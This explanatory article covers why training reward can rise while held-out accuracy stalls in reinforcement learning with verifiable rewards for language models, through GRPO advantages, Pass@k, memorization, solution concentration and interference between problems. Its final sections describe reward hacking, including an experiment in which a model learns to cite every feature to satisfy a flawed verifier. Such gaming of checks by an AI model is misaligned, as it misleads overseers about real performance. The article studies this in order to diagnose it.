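# Overfitting in reasoning reinforcement learning: when training reward rises and held-out accuracy falls

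## Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model to reason by having it attempt problems with known answers, checking each attempt with a program, and making the successful attempts more likely. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, for about twenty passes over the roughly 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. During the first five passes, the model's success on those problems and its accuracy on 500 problems outside the set both rose. After that, its success on the training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on the other 500 stopped improving.

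In some runs, accuracy on new problems levels off or, worse, falls while the training score still rises. In others, including runs on a single problem, accuracy on new problems keeps improving long after the model gets the training answer right almost every time. The training procedure is much the same in all of these runs.

### One training step

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, for example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one of the smaller Qwen models on 1,209 math problems. At each step, the training program takes 128 problems from the set, and the model writes eight answers to each. Each answer, including its reasoning, is called a rollout. The eight rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A verifier then scores each of the 1,024 rollouts 1 or 0. In mathematics, the verifier is usually a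 program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. It doesn't score the reasoning, so a sound derivation with a slip in the last line scores 0 and a lucky guess scores 1.

These scores then have to become changes to the model's weights. The usual recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same problem. In the notation of *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), rollout *i* in a group gets the advantage

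$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the larger the number. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout shares the same advantage.

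Suppose one rollout out of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct rollout gets 0.875 / 0.33, or about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125 / 0.33, or about −0.38. The other cases follow in the same way:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
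| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

(These figures use the population standard deviation. Software that divides by seven instead of eight gives +2.47 and −0.35 in the second row, and nothing below depends on the choice.)

A lone success among failures gets the largest possible upward push. When the model is nearly always right, the strongest signal is instead the push against the one failure. If all eight rollouts are right or all eight are wrong, the reward gives no signal. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) drops such groups from the update. The signal fades gradually, though, as the model gets better at a problem. If the model solves it 99 percent of the time, about 8 percent of groups of eight will still contain a failure.

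*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so a lone success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. With or without the division, the total signal from a group is largest when half its rollouts are correct, which is why many methods select problems of medium difficulty.

Wang and colleagues made eight gradient updates per step, so after the first update the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. GRPO accounts for this by multiplying each advantage by a ratio, the probability of the rollout under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Once updates push the ratio past a limit, commonly 1.2 for rollouts with positive advantages and 0.8 for those with negative advantages, pushing it further does not improve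 the objective.

Many recipes add two small terms to the objective. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model close to a reference copy, usually the model before training. A bonus for entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities, keeps the model's answers varied. Wang and colleagues used both, while Chen and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. Neither term depends on the reward, so either can still change the weights when every advantage is zero.

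### What the curves measure

The training reward is the average score the verifier gives to rollouts on the training problems. Training already computes this score, so every log includes it. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on problems not used in reinforcement learning. "Held-out" refers only to that stage. If the test problems or their answers were in the pretraining text, the test is contaminated, however carefully the experimenters split their own data.

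Training saturates when accuracy on the training problems nears its ceiling. Training on a single problem can saturate within a hundred steps, but Wang and colleagues had not seen saturation after 2,000 steps on the 1,209-problem set.

How each curve moves over the run is informative, but the size of the gap between the two curves at any one moment means little. The two sets of problems may differ in difficulty, and experimenters usually sample the answers differently. Wang and colleagues generated training rollouts at temperature 0.6 (temperature controls how random the sampling is) but ran their larger benchmarks at 0, where the model always takes its most probable token. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used 1.0 for training and 0.7 for testing.

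Both curves normally show Pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each try,

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

When *p* is 1/8, Pass@1 is 12.5 percent, Pass@8 is about 66 percent, and Pass@256 is almost exactly 100 percent. Even a problem the model solves once in a hundred tries has a Pass@256 of 92 percent. A benchmark score is the average of these values over its problems, and training can raise the average for one k while lowering it for another. For example, if training changes the success probabilities of two problems from 0.5 and 0.01 to 0.9 and 0, average Pass@1 rises from about 26 to 45 percent, but average Pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent because the model can no longer solve the second problem. Researchers often treat Pass@k at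 large k as a rough measure of which problems a model can solve at all, and Pass@1 as a measure of how reliably it solves them.

During training, *p* can only be estimated from rollouts. Chen and colleagues point out that eight rollouts give a coarse estimate, in steps of one eighth. A problem with a true success rate of 30 percent will produce eight failures on about 6 percent of visits. The training reward curve averages over many problems, so most of this noise cancels, but the measured success rate of any single problem still fluctuates.

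### Three kinds of test

Tests of accuracy on unseen problems can measure quite different things. Tan and colleagues ran the three common kinds of test on the same models. The first used 500 problems held out from the collection that supplied the training set. The second used other mathematics benchmarks, from the grade-school word problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard competition for high-school students. The third covered domains outside mathematics, including programming, logic puzzles and graduate-level science.

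After training on mathematics, the models improved on the other mathematics benchmarks, both easy and hard. Their scores on programming and science barely changed, and some of the larger models got worse at the logic puzzles.

A drop in another domain is therefore poor evidence of overfitting, if overfitting means getting better at the training problems without getting better at new ones like them. The model may have learned mathematics well and lost some other ability. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on the 1,209 math problems roughly doubled the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks, from 17.6 to 35.9 percent, but its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 48.0 to 42.2 percent. Mathematics training did not always lower the ARC-Easy score, which rose to 51.6 percent when the model was trained on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training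 set.

Harder benchmarks have a different weakness. If accuracy on AIME stalls while training reward rises, the model may have overfitted, or it may have learned all it can from problems of ordinary difficulty. New problems from the training distribution are the cleanest test for overfitting, because only they hold both subject and difficulty roughly constant. Whether a benchmark meets this condition depends on the training set. MATH-500 comes from the test portion of MATH, so it is a same-distribution test for the run of Chen and colleagues, who trained on the other portion, but not for a model trained on a different collection.

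The size of the held-out test set also matters. With 500 problems and accuracy near 70 percent, the standard error from the choice of problems is about two percentage points, so a one-point drop is not evidence that the model has got worse. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each is worth more than three points. Wang and colleagues averaged eight runs on the small benchmarks, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the error from having so few problems.

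### From steps to passes

Papers mostly report training length in steps. For questions about repetition the more useful unit is the pass, or epoch: one visit to every problem in the set. The conversion is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{\text{steps} \times \text{problems per step}}{\text{problems in the set}}$$

With 1,209 problems and 128 per step, one pass takes about 9.4 steps, and the 2,000 steps of Wang and colleagues come to about 212 passes. The same number of steps can mean very different amounts of repetition elsewhere:

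| Setup | Problems in the set | Problems per step | Steps per pass | Passes in 100 steps | Rollouts per problem in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 7,500 | 1,024 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 109 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,209 | 128 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 85 |
| Baroian and Berger, smaller dataset, without replay | 13,000 | 32 | 406 | 0.25 | 4 |

At step 100, the model in the bottom row has trained on only a quarter of its problems. Too much repetition could hardly explain a flat held-out curve at that point, though it could in the other two rows.

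Passes, gradient updates and rollouts per problem are different measures of how heavily a run reuses its data. Passes count the run's visits to each problem, gradient updates count changes to the weights, and rollouts per problem count the model's attempts at each one. Over those 2,000 steps, Wang and colleagues made 16,000 gradient updates and sampled about 1,700 rollouts per problem. The three measures can vary separately. Sampling sixteen rollouts per visit instead of eight doubles the rollouts per problem without changing the number of passes. Splitting each batch into smaller pieces gives more gradient updates from the same rollouts. When the training set is one problem, copied 128 times to fill the batch, a single step samples 1,024 rollouts for that problem.

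To isolate the effect of repetition, a study has to hold the total amount of training constant. Otherwise, a run with more passes is also a longer run, and any harm could come from the repetition or from the extra training. Tan and colleagues fix the total number of problem visits and vary the reuse factor, which is the number of passes over a subset of the problems. With a budget of 50,000 visits, for example, a reuse factor of 1 means 50,000 different problems, a factor of 25 means 2,000 problems with 25 visits each, and a factor of 100 means 500 problems with 100 visits each.

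### Revisited problems and reused rollouts

In supervised training, a model might well memorize the data after two hundred passes, because it learns to reproduce a given text, such as a worked solution, and every pass trains it toward exactly the same words.

RLVR fixes only the problem and its reference answer. Each time training returns to a problem, the current model writes new rollouts and is updated on those. On the fiftieth visit, the model may learn from a method it never tried on the first, and it learns to avoid its current mistakes. The reference answer affects the model only through the rollouts' scores. Revisiting a problem is therefore much weaker repetition than another pass over a fixed text, though experiments are needed to measure how much weaker.

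Reusing stored rollouts brings back some of the repetition that comes with training on fixed text. Sampling uses most of the compute in GRPO training, and the standard procedure discards each rollout after one use, so reusing some is appealing. But the model changes with every update, so a rollout from twenty steps ago was sampled from a different model than the one now being trained. Yoo and colleagues delete stored rollouts after ten steps, keep all the fresh ones in each batch, and add half as many old ones, favoring those with large advantages. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points over plain GRPO. They acknowledge that the old rollouts still bias the update, though their method limits the bias. When they drew old and new rollouts from one common pool, their largest model ended below plain GRPO.

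*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes a more selective form of reuse. If all the new rollouts for a problem fail, a correct one from an earlier step replaces one of the failures. In a group of eight, that old solution would get an advantage of +2.65, so the update would most strongly reinforce a solution that the current model did not write.

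Baroian and Berger's method replays problems but not the model's earlier answers, so the model writes new answers each time. They still cap the number of extra visits, at fifteen in their main runs, and make each problem wait ten steps before it returns, because they expect concentrated reuse of a few problems to raise the risk of overfitting.

Fresh rollouts protect less against overfitting as a run goes on. Chen and colleagues describe a loop in which the model samples its most likely correct solutions most often, so training reinforces them most often and makes them even more likely. In later passes, new rollouts for a familiar problem may be nearly identical to the old ones, which would make training on them much more like another pass over a fixed text.

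## Why training reward can rise without better general reasoning

RLVR raises a model's average success on the problems in its training set, but the people who run it want success on the whole population of problems that the set came from. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the chance that a model with weights $\theta$ solves problem $x$ on one try, the two averages are

$$\hat{J}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(x_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,p_\theta(x)\,]$$

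where $N$ is the number of training problems and $\mathcal{D}$ is the population. The training reward estimates $\hat{J}$, and accuracy on held-out problems from the same source estimates $J$. Only $\hat{J}$ enters the update. Whether $J$ rises with it depends on how the model achieves its extra successes.

### What a finite training set can guarantee

Take a model that somebody fixed before drawing the problems. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, keeps the two averages close. With 95 percent probability they differ by at most

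$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2N}}$$

This margin is about 0.01 for 17,000 problems, 0.04 for 1,209 and 0.48 for 8, assuming each $p_\theta(x)$ is known exactly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) adds a smaller term for the error in estimating $p_\theta(x)$ from a limited number of sampled answers.

Training on the problems violates the condition behind the inequality, because the weights then depend on which problems were in the set. If 1,000 models can each solve half of all problems and each is given eight, on average about four models will get all eight right by luck, and picking the top scorer will select one of them. Gradient descent searches over far more than 1,000 settings of the weights. At the extreme, a model that had only memorized the $N$ answers would have $\hat{J} = 1$ and $J$ near 0, however large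 $N$ was.

A bound that still holds after training has to account for this search. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues prove, the term $\ln(2/0.05)$ grows by $C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of bits needed to write down the change in the weights. The bound then holds for any training procedure and any number of passes. If the change fits into 1,000 bits, the margin is about 0.14 for 17,000 problems and 0.54 for 1,209. Once the change takes up about three bits per training problem, the margin exceeds 1 for a training set of any size, and the bound guarantees nothing. A three-digit answer takes about ten bits, so the bound cannot rule out memorization for any update large enough to store the answers.

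Ordinary updates take millions of bits to store. To get useful lower bounds on accuracy, Zhu and colleagues used between about 439,000 and 2.5 million problems per domain. They first trained a four-billion-parameter model with RLVR, then trained a second copy to imitate it by adjusting only a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The compressed copy's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the base model's. An ordinary run on a few thousand problems has no such guarantee, though it may still generalize well.

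Hoeffding's inequality applies to a held-out set if nobody has used the set to make choices. For 500 problems the margin of error is 0.06, and it grows to 0.08 if the experimenters report the best of twenty checkpoints.

The same problem occurs outside language models. In the late 2010s, researchers who trained agents on a fixed set of video game levels found that the agents could master those levels and still play new levels of the same game badly. A language model starts with far more general skill than those agents had, so it has less need to exploit the details of its training problems, but its updates still come only from those problems.

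### Four routes to a higher score

Four mechanisms could separate the curves or flatten them, and several can operate in the same run. They differ in what they predict:

| Route | Training reward | Held-out Pass@1 | Held-out Pass@k at large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link from problem to answer | Rises toward 1 | Flat, or falls if recall displaces reasoning | Flat or falls |
| Concentration on a few solutions | Rises | Rises, then levels off | Falls |
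| Interference between problems | Rises on average | Falls if losses outweigh gains | Usually falls |
| Loss of signal | Levels off near its ceiling | Levels off | Levels off |

### A direct link from problem to answer

All the tokens in a successful rollout share one advantage, so an update strengthens both the derivation and the tendency to write that answer after that problem. If the second effect is stronger, the model can make a mistake in the derivation and still finish with the correct answer, and the verifier will reward it.

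Training gives the model an incentive to recall answers instead of deriving them, because a derivation of several hundred tokens can fail in many places and a recalled answer in only one. If the model solves a training problem 70 percent of the time by deriving the answer, reliable recall would raise that to 100 percent. Recall doesn't help on new problems, so held-out accuracy stays the same, or drops if the model has become careless about its derivations. Pass@k on the training problems would remain excellent throughout, so only testing on new problems can reveal the damage.

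### How quickly could a model memorize answers this way?

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information. The policy-gradient update is a direction multiplied by an advantage. The direction comes from the rollout, which the model wrote itself, so only the advantage provides new information about which answers are right. With a reward of 0 or 1, this is at most one bit per rollout on average. Supervised training on a written solution can provide information at every token, and Thinking Machines estimates that it provides roughly 1,000 times more per token when rollouts are thousands of tokens long.

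A pass/fail reward carries a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. It carries about 0.54 bits at a success rate of 1/8, 0.08 bits at 99 percent, and 0.01 bits for a blind guess among 1,000 possible answers. The model also has to write an answer before the reward can reinforce it. Blind guessing would take 1,000 rollouts on average to hit a three-digit answer once, or 125 passes at eight rollouts per pass.

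Thinking Machines supported the argument with an experiment that compared training all of a model's weights with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. One run used about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. On an eight-billion-parameter model, training the smallest add-on, with about three million parameters, worked as well as training all the weights.

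But three million parameters are plenty for memorizing answers. A thousand three-digit answers come to about 10,000 bits. Earlier research that the company cites found that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, the answers would fit into 5,000 parameters. That figure comes from long training on synthetic data, and a reinforcement learning run would probably store answers less efficiently. Even at a hundredth of the efficiency, the answers would take up 500,000 parameters and fit into the smallest add-on.

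Limited information is not much of an obstacle to memorizing answers in long runs either. Wang and colleagues' run on 1,209 problems could supply up to one bit per rollout, or 1,700 bits per problem, when ten would be enough. The model also rarely has to guess blindly. If it solves a problem by reasoning one time in eight, it will usually write the correct answer within its first two groups of rollouts, and later updates can strengthen that answer directly. The one-bit limit is an average over outcomes, so a single rare success can still identify a ten-bit answer at once.

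Memorization should therefore be slow for problems that the model can't yet solve, but counting bits gives much less reason to expect this for problems that it solves occasionally. For those problems, the outcome depends on whether updates strengthen the derivation or the shortcut, which can't be determined by counting bits. Training on wrong reference answers tests this more directly, because no sound derivation should reach them.

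### Concentration on a few solutions

A model can also raise its training reward without storing any answers, by relying more heavily on solutions that already work. The loop that Chen and colleagues describe, in which likely correct solutions get sampled and reinforced most often, has a simple mathematical form. Consider one problem with a common correct solution, a rarer correct solution and a set of wrong answers. Give each of the three its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and follow the gradient of the average reward. The score of a correct solution $y$ then rises at the rate

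$$\pi(y)\,(1 - p)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $p$ is the total probability of success. The more common solution rises faster, although both earn the same reward. Starting from probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, the model moves as follows:

| Success rate | Common correct solution | Rarer correct solution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
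| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Almost all of the gain goes to the solution that was more likely at the start. As the success rate rises from 90 to 99 percent, the rarer solution loses more than half its probability, even though it never failed.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, study the choice between whole approaches, which may differ in how often they succeed. They split a rollout into two stages: the model picks a reasoning pattern $r$ for the question $q$, then carries it out with a success rate $s(r)$ that training does not change. If the objective includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

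$$\pi^*(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s(r)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one pattern succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum multiplies the odds in favor of the better pattern by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.001$, a more typical value, it multiplies them by $e^{100}$, so practically all the probability goes to the better pattern.

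How quickly training converges on the best reasoning pattern depends on the starting model. Chen, Li and Zou prove that convergence is fast when the model's initial accuracy exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best one. If the second-best pattern's success rate is higher than the initial accuracy, the model may first use that pattern more often, which slows the shift to the best one. The proven upper bound on the length of this stage can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern's initial share shrinks. These results apply to a simplified model with a separate parameter for each transition and no KL penalty. They also cover only a single question, so they don't show whether the pattern that training favors would suit a new one.

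The assumption of fixed success rates has some experimental support. Chen, Li and Zou gave a trained model the openings of solutions written by the base model, which forced it to continue in a given pattern. On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, the success rate within each pattern barely changed after training, but the trained model chose the successful patterns far more often. Another language model sorted most of the solutions into patterns, and the researchers caution that these categories need further validation.

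*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), which also used Countdown, likewise found the narrowing at the start of solutions. RLVR changed the likelihood of opening choices 11 to 16 times as much as that of later steps. After training, the model almost never started some solutions that it could still carry out. Interventions on the opening restored up to 38 percent of solution coverage without changing Pass@1.

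A model that learns to prefer one approach can be learning something general. If checking each step works best on the training problems, it probably works best on similar new ones too, and held-out Pass@1 should rise. This gain stops when the model already uses the preferred approach most of the time. The model can overfit if the approach that does best on the $N$ training problems is a poor choice for the wider population of problems, which is more likely when $N$ is small. In either case, Pass@k at large k can fall, because some problems can be solved only with approaches the model has stopped using.

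### Why more success may add nothing to Pass@k

RLVR gives no reward for keeping those approaches available. For one problem, the value to Pass@k of a small increase in the success probability $p$ is the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1 - (1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For Pass@1 this is always 1, so an extra percentage point is worth the same at any level. For Pass@256 it is 256 when $p$ is 0, drops to 1 when $p$ is about 2 percent, and at $p = 1/8$ comes to

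$$256 \times \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{255} \approx 4 \times 10^{-13}$$

At that point, Pass@256 is only about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$ below 1. Raising the success rate from 1/8 to 1 would add 87.5 percentage points to Pass@1 and almost nothing to Pass@256. The same updates also change weights that the model uses for every other problem, so they can lower Pass@256 on those problems.

Chen and colleagues infer that once one rollout in eight succeeds on a problem, most further updates on it are wasted if the goal is to raise Pass@256. This is a little too strong, because one success in eight does not show that the problem's true success rate $p$ is 1/8. A problem with a true rate of 1 percent yields at least one success on about 8 percent of visits, and its derivative is still near 20. Chen and colleagues allow for this in a second calculation, which treats all values of $p$ as equally likely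 beforehand and averages the derivative over those consistent with the rollouts. The expected derivative is then 0.27 after one success and 8.73 after none, a ratio of about 32 to 1. Even the smaller value is far above the derivative at $p = 1/8$, which is on the order of $10^{-13}$.

Zero successes are ambiguous too. A problem with a Pass@256 of 99 percent will still produce eight failures on about 87 percent of visits.

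If a model's Pass@1 rises on new problems while its Pass@256 falls, this isn't overfitting in the ordinary sense, because its single answers have become more reliable. However, the model now solves fewer of those problems when given 256 attempts.

### Interference between problems

Every problem shares the same weights, so an update made for one of them alters the model's behavior on the rest. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a first-order formula for the effect. If the model trains on rollout $y$ for problem $x$, the log-probability of another solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by approximately

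$$\eta \; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big] \; A(x, y)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. The bracket is the dot product of two gradients. It is positive if the weight changes that would make one solution more likely would also make the other more likely.

The same formula describes both generalization and damage. When training reinforces a correct rollout, a correct solution to an unseen problem becomes more likely if the bracket is positive and less likely if it is negative. Penalizing a wrong rollout can also cause damage: if the rollout closely resembles a correct solution to another problem, that solution becomes less likely too.

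If an update worsens the model's performance on another training problem, the failures show up on the next pass through the training set, and later updates can repair the damage. Problems outside the set get no such correction, so held-out losses can accumulate over many passes while the training reward keeps rising. Interference can therefore lower held-out Pass@1 even if the model has memorized no answers.

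Nguyen, La and colleagues looked for interference by training a model on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracking the probability of solutions that the base model had written. The correct solutions became less likely during training. Average Pass@1 on four benchmarks rose, but Pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of earlier correct solutions coincided with larger drops in Pass@128.

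This evidence fits interference and concentration equally well. A model that settles on one correct solution to a problem becomes less likely to produce the other correct solutions, even without any influence from other problems. Tracking the success rate on each problem would better distinguish the two explanations, because under interference the rate should fall on some problems.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) trains on one problem at a time. In one case, training raised success on a problem from 11 to 16 out of 16 rollouts, while success on a family of problems the model had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64. The score on a broader development set fell from 78.12 to 75.00 percent. Revisiting a whole set of problems in every pass should make such collapses rarer, because training would keep correcting the model's errors on problems it had mastered.

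Pretraining may largely determine whether training on one problem helps or harms performance on another. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that a linear approximation around the base model often describes an RLVR-trained model well. When this approximation holds, the model fits new data mostly with features it already has, so it improves quickly on problems that suit those features and slowly on others.

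They tested the idea on a much simpler system, an image classifier first trained on data in which some classes were far more common than others. GRPO training on the rare classes raised Pass@k at first, but with prolonged training Pass@k declined as the classifier made more errors on the common classes. Pass@k did not decline this way in a classifier that started from random weights. Because an image classifier writes no reasoning, the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how strong it is in language models. It does show that training on harder material can cause forgetting, as prolonged practice on easy problems can.

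### Loss of signal

A flat curve can also mean that training has run out of things to correct. GRPO learns from differences within a group, and the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

The chance that eight independent attempts at a problem include both successes and failures is over 99 percent when the model solves the problem half the time, but only 34 percent when it solves it 95 percent of the time. In Chen and colleagues' run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0 to 64.3 percent.

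The model learns nothing from problems on which it never earns a reward, as Thinking Machines notes. The training reward may therefore level off well below 100 percent, with the model solving the easy problems but not the hardest ones.

If lost signal is the only cause, training reward and held-out accuracy level off together. The model has not become worse at anything, and suitable new problems should make both rise again. If training reward keeps rising while held-out accuracy stays flat, the updates are still changing the model, so lost signal alone cannot explain the gap.

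Some algorithms keep updating on solved problems. Plain REINFORCE, one of the methods Chen and colleagues compare, scores rollouts +1 or −1 and subtracts a running average of past rewards. A group of eight successes still gets a positive advantage as long as that average is below 1. Training keeps reinforcing whichever correct solutions the model samples, so probability can keep concentrating on them, even on problems that would contribute nothing under GRPO.

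## Telling overfitting from reward hacking and numerical collapse

Held-out accuracy can also fall without overfitting. If the verifier accepts rollouts that don't do the intended task, the model can learn to raise its training reward by producing them, which is reward hacking. If the optimization breaks down, for example because of rounding errors, the model gets worse at everything, and the held-out curve alone looks much as it would under overfitting. Adding training problems may reduce overfitting, but it won't fix a faulty verifier or rounding errors.

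### Two sets of problems and two checks

Experimenters can usually tell overfitting, reward hacking and numerical collapse apart using four scores. They test the model on training problems and on new problems of the same kind, then grade both sets of answers with the training verifier and again with a stricter check. The stricter check might be a set of hidden tests for a program, or a person reading the derivation for a math problem.

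| Cause | Training verifier, training problems | Training verifier, new problems | Stricter check, training problems | Stricter check, new problems | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that carries over | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises | None needed |
| Overfitting | Rises | Flat or falls | Rises | Flat or falls | None reliable |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | Many rollouts use the same trick |
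| Numerical collapse | Usually falls | Usually falls | Falls | Falls | Often a jump in gradient norms or entropy, or a growing gap between sampling and training probabilities |

An overfit model scores higher on the training problems than on the held-out problems, whichever check grades its answers. Reward hacking instead makes the training verifier's scores higher than the other check's on both sets of problems, so a held-out set graded only by the training verifier can miss it completely.

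The table gives the wrong diagnosis when a hack works only on particular training problems. For example, one problem may have a wrong reference answer, or the tests for one programming task may omit an important case. The model can learn to exploit that flaw, but doing so earns no reward on new problems. The training verifier's scores then look exactly like overfitting, and only the stricter check on the training problems shows that the model did not really improve on them.

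Memorized answers can look like either overfitting or reward hacking. If a model recalls the right answer but writes a faulty derivation before it, the rollout will pass a check that compares only answers, and the problem looks like overfitting. The same rollout will fail a check of the derivation, which makes the problem look like a reward hack confined to the training set. Experimenters have to decide whether the task was to give the answer or to derive it before they choose a stricter check.

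These causes can also occur together. Suppose 40 of every 100 problems, in both the training and new problems, have a flaw that the model learns to exploit, and the model also learns real solutions to another 30 of every 100 training problems that don't carry over to new ones. The training verifier's score then rises by 70 points on the training problems and 40 on the new ones, while the score under the stricter check rises by 30 and 0. This pattern matches no row of the table, but both effects can still be measured. The hack accounts for the 40-point difference between the two checks on new problems, and overfitting accounts for the 30-point difference between the two sets under the stricter check.

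### A verifier with a known flaw

Researchers usually can't compute a perfect score for every rollout, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built an artificial task where a program can. The task uses policy gates, lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features of the request, such as the user's role and login level. The model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and has to explain in a few sentences which features led to that decision.

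There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever values the other features take, and that no longer does so if any one of them is left out. The true reward compares the features that the model cites with these reasons. Precision $P$ is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall $R$ is the share of a single minimal reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. Apart from small penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision, the reward is

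$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

One of the degraded verifiers, the sufficiency proxy, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always passes. In one rollout late in training, the model cited eight features when only three mattered. The explanation had a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its true reward was about 0.55, but the proxy gave it 1.00.

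Arunkumar and colleagues first taught a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write such explanations by imitation. They then trained copies of it for 150 steps on 12 gates, each copy with a different verifier, and logged every rollout's exact score alongside its training reward. The final test used 96 requests from four gates absent from training. Before reinforcement learning, the true reward on those requests was 0.731.

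With the sufficiency proxy, the true reward on the held-out requests fell to 0.667, while the proxy's score on them ended at 0.940. Anyone who looked only at the proxy would have concluded that the model had learned the task and could apply it to new gates. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so the model could improve, and the flawed verifier prevented it from doing so.

The fall from 0.731 to 0.667 is less certain than the difference from the exact-reward runs. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the fall is between two and three standard errors. Those errors were also calculated as if the 96 requests were independent, although they come from only four gates. A second run with the proxy ended lower, at 0.639. The average number of features the model cited rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations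 got slightly shorter in both runs, so monitoring for growing length would have missed the hack.

The other degraded verifiers produced different patterns:

| Verifier used in training | Its own score at the end of training | True reward on held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward, two runs | 0.932 and 0.887 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy, two runs | 1.000 and 0.988 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
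| Decision only, one run | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 15 percent of features, two runs | 0.515 and 0.346 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Rules with one missing, two runs | 0.619 and 0.458 | 0.875 and 0.840 |

The decision-only verifier checks the decision but not the explanation, much as a math verifier checks the answer but not the derivation. Almost every rollout named the right decision from the start, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The scores look like reward hacking because the training verifier gives full marks while the true reward is flat, but the model wasn't exploiting anything. The share of groups in which every rollout gets the same reward would distinguish this case from hacking.

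Random errors lowered both the verifier's score and the true reward even though the optimizer was stable, so a fall in both scores is not enough to diagnose numerical collapse. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones but did little harm, because GRPO-style training compares rollouts within a group and this verifier still mostly ranked them correctly. A widening gap between two checks is a much stronger warning sign than a constant one.

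A second implementation reproduced the direction of the sufficiency proxy's damage but not its size. In all ten runs, the true reward ended below that of the matching exact-reward run, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the shortfall was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. All the models were small and the task is unusual, so the experiment shows what a hack looks like but not how common such hacks are in mathematics training.

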